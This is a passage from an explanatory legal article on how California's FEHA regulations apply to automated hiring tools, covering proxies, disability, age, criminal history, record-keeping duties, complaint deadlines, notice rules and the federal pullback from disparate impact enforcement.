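Only about 40% of the study's applicants reported their race, so the researchers expect that they undercounted adverse impact, though the rates could be off in either direction if people who report their race perform differently from those who don't. The applicants came from many countries, and the findings may not carry over to other vendors or to tools that read résumés. The researchers also had no data on how well anyone did the job, on employers' final decisions, or on whether a less discriminatory model was available. They therefore have strong evidence on the first step of an adverse impact case and almost none on the other two. An employer defending such a tool would have to show that applicants who play the games the way its current staff do are likely to do the job well.

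Bommasani and colleagues also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions received no recommendation for any of them, more than expected by chance. To establish a FEHA violation, an applicant rejected everywhere by one vendor's models would still have to connect the rejections to a protected characteristic.

### Proxies

The pymetrics games had no explicit questions about race, but the disparities still appeared. Deleting protected fields from a tool's data therefore does not reliably prevent them. The regulations address part of this problem by covering proxies, which they define as characteristics or categories "closely correlated" with a protected one. In 2024, the California Civil Rights Council had proposed "correlated" without "closely", which could have covered almost anything on a résumé, since most facts about people correlate at least faintly with age, sex or race. The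 final text does not specify how strong the correlation must be.

The rules do not list proxies. Mondaq's *California Adopts New Rules Expanding the FEHA's Reach to AI Tool Developers* gives zip code, first name, college attended, credit history and hobbies as possible proxies, drawn from the wider literature. Using one of these is not automatically unlawful, because section 11009(f) prohibits a proxy that discriminates, and the usual defenses apply. An ambulance service whose crews must reach the station within minutes has a better reason to consider addresses than an insurer hiring for remote work.

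Section 11028(b) of the regulations prohibits discrimination based on an accent unless the accent materially interferes with the person's ability to do the job. The section now expressly covers discrimination through an automated-decision system. An employer whose interview software gives lower scores to people with a Vietnamese accent would have to prove such interference, and a general preference for "clear communicators" would not be enough.

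### Disability, timed games and face analysis

Selection rates are least useful for disability. Employers must keep data on applicants' race, sex and national origin, but not on disability, and disabilities differ so much that an average for all disabled applicants might hide the exclusion of a few. Under section 11072(b)(1), applicants do not need statistical comparisons to show that a test screened them out because of a disability. An employer with excellent four-fifths results can therefore still lose a case brought by a single applicant whose hand tremor slowed her in a reaction game. *Section 11072 Employee Selection*, the version of the regulation before the 2025 rules, had the same sentence about statistical comparisons.

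An employer can defend a game that measures reaction time by showing business necessity, but only if no less discriminatory test would serve its goals as effectively. The test must also measure the skill it claims to measure, rather than an applicant's disability, unless the disability affects that skill. Reaction time may matter for a crane operator, but if an applicant for an accounting job has a tremor, the game would mostly measure the tremor.

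Employers may also have to provide reasonable accommodation, such as extra time, a screen reader or a different assessment. The California Civil Rights Council's final text specifically mentions this duty for tools that measure reaction time or dexterity or analyze voices or faces, and it covers both religious and disability accommodation. The 2024 proposal said such tools might discriminate but did not mention accommodation in that passage. The rule is stricter for software that screens people by their schedules. If the screening has an adverse impact, it must be job-related and necessary, and the application must include a way to request an accommodation.

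When someone needs an individualized assessment, running the automated tool does not count as one "in the absence of additional process or actions." So if a deaf applicant objects to a voice-scoring interview, the employer can't respond by just running the recording through the software again.

Some tests are unlawful before a job offer even if they predict performance well. Section 11071(a) prohibits medical and psychological examinations and inquiries at that stage, and section 11071(e) extends the ban to automated ones. These may include a question, puzzle or game that is "likely to elicit information about a disability." A questionnaire that asks how often someone feels too low to get out of bed would probably be covered. After making an offer, the employer may give such an examination if everyone entering a similar position takes it.

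The 2024 proposal went much further, listing personality questions about optimism, emotional stability, extroversion or introversion, and "intensity" as possible medical or psychological examinations, along with games that evaluate physical or mental abilities. On a strict reading, employers could not have used many personality tests and screening games until after a job offer. The Council dropped the list but kept the standard based on what a test is likely to reveal. Employers can still ask whether a sales applicant enjoys meeting people, but they have to judge for themselves when a question about mood is likely to reveal information about health.

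### Applicants aged 40 or older

Under section 11076(a), a neutral practice that has an adverse impact on applicants aged 40 or older creates a presumption of discrimination, and the section now expressly includes automated-decision systems. The usual defense of business necessity and the search for a less discriminatory alternative both apply.

Section 11079 contains stricter rules for applications. An employer may not use an online form that requires applicants to enter their age or that has drop-down menus with age-based cut-off dates. Asking for graduation dates is also generally unlawful. The section treats any automated-decision system that "limits or screens out older applicants" as discriminatory unless age is a bona fide occupational qualification, meaning that the job requires someone of a particular age.

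This seems to conflict with section 11076. Suppose a résumé ranker favors recent experience with a new programming language and therefore rejects more people over 40. Section 11076 lets the employer argue business necessity. Under a literal reading of section 11079, the employer would instead have to show that the job requires youth, which hardly any programming job does. A court could reconcile the two sections by limiting section 11079 to tools that select by age or something close to it, but the text does not make that distinction. Until a court does, an employer has reason to examine results for older applicants especially carefully.

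### Criminal history

Employers generally may not ask about or consider an applicant's criminal history before making a conditional job offer. Section 11017.1(a) now explicitly bans using an automated-decision system to do so. A tool that searches the web for arrest reports while ranking résumés breaks this rule even if it treats every group alike. The exceptions include criminal justice agencies, farm labor contractors and jobs for which the law requires the employer to run a criminal history check.

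Before withdrawing an offer because of a conviction, the employer must assess the applicant individually, considering how serious the offense was, how much time has passed and what the job involves. It must also give the applicant written notice and at least five business days to respond. Software that automatically withdraws the offer when a conviction appears skips these steps. Even after making an offer, the employer may not consider some records, such as sealed convictions.

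Applicants can show adverse impact more easily in cases about criminal convictions than in other cases. State or national conviction statistics that show a substantial disparity are presumed to be enough, so the applicant does not need the employer's own data. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence about its area, the job or the convictions concerned. If the employer applies a fixed cut-off that includes convictions seven or more years old, its policy is also generally presumed to be too broad for the job.

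## Keeping records and dealing with complaints

Section 11013 of the regulations requires employers, employment agencies, unions and apprenticeship programs covered by FEHA to keep computer files from a hiring tool for at least four years. Without this rule, an employer or vendor might delete much of the evidence in a dispute over the tool, such as an applicant's score and the cut-off that excluded them.

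### What an employer must keep

The record-keeping duty covers any record an employer creates or receives that deals with an employment practice and affects someone's chance of a job or another employment benefit. The California Civil Rights Council's March 2025 text lists applications, personnel files and referral records, which employers were used to keeping, and adds "selection criteria" and "automated-decision system data."

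Automated-decision system data includes any data a tool uses to assess people, such as résumés, answers and reaction times, and any data that results, such as scores and the decisions that followed. It also includes any data used to develop the tool or customize it for a particular employer. For example, when pymetrics trained a model on the gameplay of a client's own staff, that gameplay would have counted. It is less clear whether the model itself counts as data "used in" applying the system. If a vendor updates its model every month and the employer saves only the scores, the employer can later show who passed but may be unable to explain why.

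The four years start when the record is made or when the personnel action is taken, whichever is later. If a tool scores an applicant on 10 January 2026 and the employer rejects her on 3 March 2026, the employer must keep the score until 3 March 2030. Software that automatically deletes files four years after they are created would delete the score seven weeks too early.

The Council changed the retention period in its regulations from two years to four to match Senate Bill 807, a 2021 statute. The express mention of automated-decision system data is new. The Council said in 2024 that this data was essential for assessing whether a system had caused disparate treatment or an adverse impact.

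It is hard to tell from scores whether a tool has an adverse impact without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Section 11013(b) requires employers to keep data on every applicant's race, sex and national origin, and generally bars them from using it in hiring decisions. The California Civil Rights Council's May 2024 proposal would have kept the retention period for this data at two years but required four for the scores, so an employer could have ended up with two years of scores that nobody could sort by race or sex. The final text requires four years for both. Employers may still keep statistical summaries instead of the original forms, but a summary of all applicants for a job does not show whom the tool rejected.

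An employer that learns of a FEHA complaint against it must keep the relevant records for longer, until the time for suing has run out and all proceedings, including appeals, have ended. Besides the complainant's own file, these records include the applications and test papers of everyone else who sought the same position at that facility, the automated-decision system data, and the personnel records of employees in similar positions. If 600 people played a screening game for a dispatcher's job and one of them complains, the employer must keep all 600 results.

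### When the vendor holds the data

The 2024 proposal would have required anyone who sold or provided a hiring tool, or ran one for an employer, to keep the training set, modeling, assessment criteria and outputs for at least four years after the employer last used it. The California Civil Rights Council's main reasons were that people often wrongly believed FEHA's record-keeping rules did not apply to vendors, and that employers may not hold the records themselves.

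The Council later dropped the paragraph and narrowed the definition of automated-decision system data. The 2024 definition covered all data used to develop a system, including general training data. The final definition covers development data only if it helped to build or customize the tool for a particular employer. It therefore excludes résumés that a vendor used to train a product it sells to everyone, unless the tool also draws on them when assessing applicants.

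TechEquity and the other worker groups that wanted the vendor duty back had a good practical argument, since an employer cannot produce records it never had. But the paragraph imposing that duty also covered "other selection criteria," which was broad enough that it could have applied to the publisher of a paper aptitude test. A vendor with a long-standing customer might have had to store a training set full of personal information for decades. The Council's authority to impose the duty was also doubtful, because the statute behind the rule, Government Code section 12946, applies to employers, unions and employment agencies, not to companies that only sell software.

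Some vendors probably still have to keep records. A company that screens applicants as an employer's agent has the same duty as its client.

The wording does not settle whether an employer must keep scores that only its vendor held. If a vendor scores 400 applicants on its own servers, sends the employer the top 30 and deletes everything else after 90 days, the employer could argue that it never "created or received" the other 370 scores. A rejected applicant could reply that the vendor created them as the employer's agent. Relying on the first argument would be risky for the employer, because without the scores it would also struggle to show that the tool was fair.

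The safest course is for the employer to put record-keeping terms in its contract with the vendor. The vendor can agree to keep each score for four years after the hiring decision, suspend deletion when a complaint arrives, and give the employer the data if the contract ends. Vendors may resist disclosing how their models work, but they have less reason to treat an applicant's score or an employer's chosen cut-off as a trade secret.

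### From rejection to lawsuit

An applicant must normally file a complaint with the Civil Rights Department before suing under FEHA. Government Code section 12960 allows three years from the discriminatory act, so the applicant the employer rejected on 3 March 2026 has until 3 March 2029. Her complaint must name whoever she believes discriminated against her. If she might want to sue the vendor as well as the employer, she should name both.

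She can then ask for an immediate right-to-sue notice, which allows her to go to court. This is faster, but the Department will not investigate her complaint. If she chooses an investigation, the Department can demand documents from the employer, try to settle the dispute and bring its own lawsuit. An investigation is particularly useful if all she has seen of the tool is a rejection email, because with an immediate notice she would have to obtain the tool's data through the court process.

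If the Department investigates but does not sue, section 12965 generally requires it to issue the notice within a year of the complaint, or two years for a complaint on behalf of a group. The applicant then has one year to sue. If she complains on 1 March 2029 and receives her notice on 1 March 2030, she can sue as late as 1 March 2031. The ordinary four-year retention period would have ended a year earlier, but the employer can't delete the records once it knows of the complaint.

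If an applicant wins her case, a court can order the employer to hire her or give her back pay. Under section 11009(a), the court can also find that the employer broke the law even if she doesn't prove that she lost any pay. This could matter to an applicant whom a biased tool screened out early, when she might not have been hired anyway.

### How an applicant would find out

All this assumes that the applicant suspects software was involved. The Council's rules contain no general requirement that employers tell applicants they use an automated-decision system. Employers must display a notice about FEHA on their premises, but someone who applies online may never go there. Derek Mobley inferred that software had rejected him partly from the speed of a reply in the middle of the night. An applicant who received the same email three days later would have less reason to suspect software.

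If an applicant first learns the relevant facts after the three years have passed, section 12960 extends the deadline by at most 90 days. For the rejection of 3 March 2026, the extended deadline would be 1 June 2029 at the latest.

In 2025, the Legislature tried to make employers notify applicants and workers when they used AI in workplace decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the measure, Senate Bill 7 or the "No Robo Bosses" Act, on 13 October 2025, less than two weeks after the Council's rules took effect. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* describes the notice requirement. Newsom shared the sponsor's concerns but found the bill overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* reports that he objected in particular to "unfocused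 notification requirements" for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools."

Some applicants will receive notice under separate regulations on automated decision-making from the California Privacy Protection Agency. These apply to for-profit businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law, including those with annual revenue above about $26.6 million. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the version the state approved in September 2025. Covered businesses must explain the technology before using it for a significant decision such as hiring, and must give people access to information about how it was used on them. People can also opt out in some cases. A business need not offer an opt-out for a hiring tool if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

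The privacy rules cover fewer tools than the Council's because they apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool falls outside them if a person with authority to change the decision understands the tool's output and reviews it along with other relevant information. The recruiter described earlier, who reads only the top 30 of 400 ranked applications, may be sufficiently involved in the decisions about those 30. But she does not seem to have reviewed the other 370, so the employer arguably owes notice because of them.

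Newsom signed a narrower successor to the vetoed bill, Senate Bill 947, on 30 September 2026. The law, whose final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027 and mainly covers decisions to discipline or fire employees. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for such a decision. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result with other information, such as the employee's work or a manager's evaluation, or with the underlying data. The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it used the system and that a person reviewed the decision. The employee can ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

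| | Council's rules | Privacy agency's rules | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main decisions covered | Hiring and other employment decisions | Significant decisions, including hiring, without enough human involvement | Discipline and firing |
| Notice that software was used | No general duty | Before use | With the decision |
| Applies from | 1 October 2025 | 1 January 2027 for tools already in use | 1 July 2027 |
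| Enforcement | The Department and private lawsuits | The privacy agency and the attorney general | The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |

SB 947 gives rejected applicants no right to notice or to their data. But its ban on using automated systems to violate civil rights laws is broader than its other prohibitions. The ban is not expressly limited to discipline or firing, so the Labor Commissioner could arguably seek the law's $500 penalty for a discriminatory hiring tool. Employers that comply with SB 947's notice rules are excused from similar notice duties in other state laws, but not from the privacy agency's regulations.

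### Enforcement since October 2025

The deadlines for complaining and suing are so long that it is too early to judge the Council's rules by the number of reported cases. An applicant rejected by a tool on 1 October 2025, the first day the rules applied, can complain until October 2028 and might not sue until 2030. Private plaintiffs, not the Department, brought the most prominent FEHA litigation over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, and the June 2026 ruling in that case appears to rest on law that predates the rules.

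The federal government has largely withdrawn from adverse impact enforcement. An April 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible." The EEOC then announced that from 30 September 2025 it would no longer investigate claims based solely on adverse impact, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. California's rules took effect on 1 October 2025.

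On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact under Title VII, the main federal employment discrimination statute, are unconstitutional. Its Office of Legal Counsel reasoned that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. In its view, an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. The person suing must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify a fairer alternative that would work equally well.

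California's standard is stricter for employers. The department said that practices such as aptitude tests and criminal background checks would not violate Title VII merely because their results differ between groups. In California, an employer cannot justify an aptitude test that has an adverse impact merely by showing that the test is useful, and criminal background checks face separate restrictions.

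The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) pointed out that it does not amend Title VII or eliminate private or state-law claims. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion could complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. California employers have the same reasons to test as before.

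In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general, including those of Massachusetts and California, responded to the federal campaign with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They called disparate impact liability a "longstanding, constitutional tool" and said that neither the president nor federal agencies could rewrite laws passed by Congress. The guidance creates no new obligations. In practice, the attorneys general are telling employers that these states still intend to enforce their laws.

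The federal government could still challenge state law directly. The April 2025 order also directed the US attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact laws. Until a court or Congress accepts that argument, FEHA applies as before.

### The future of the Uniform Guidelines

In its June opinion, the DOJ also declared the Uniform Guidelines unlawful and called their process for validating hiring criteria "incomprehensible," according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). The EEOC, which is party to the guidelines along with other federal agencies, now plans to rescind its version. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported a projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw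 Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Rescinding the guidelines would probably not remove them from California law. Section 11017 of the state's regulations adopts them independently and cites the 1978 text. In *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948), the California Supreme Court held that a statute that specifically refers to another law normally incorporates that law as it stood at the time, even if it is later repealed. A court would probably read the Council's regulation the same way. The EEOC has said that its action would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines. California could therefore still expect a national employer to validate a test under the 1978 standards after the EEOC no longer does.

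Federal record-keeping may shrink as well. The EEOC plans to propose rescinding the record-keeping requirements tied to the guidelines, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*. CUPA-HR (2026), an association for human resources staff in higher education, explained that the EEOC also proposed in July 2026 to end the federal reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex. California requires employers with 100 or more employees to prepare a similar report every year but accepts the federal one instead. If the federal report ends, those employers will no longer have that option, but they will still have to report under section 11013 and keep their applicants' data for four years.
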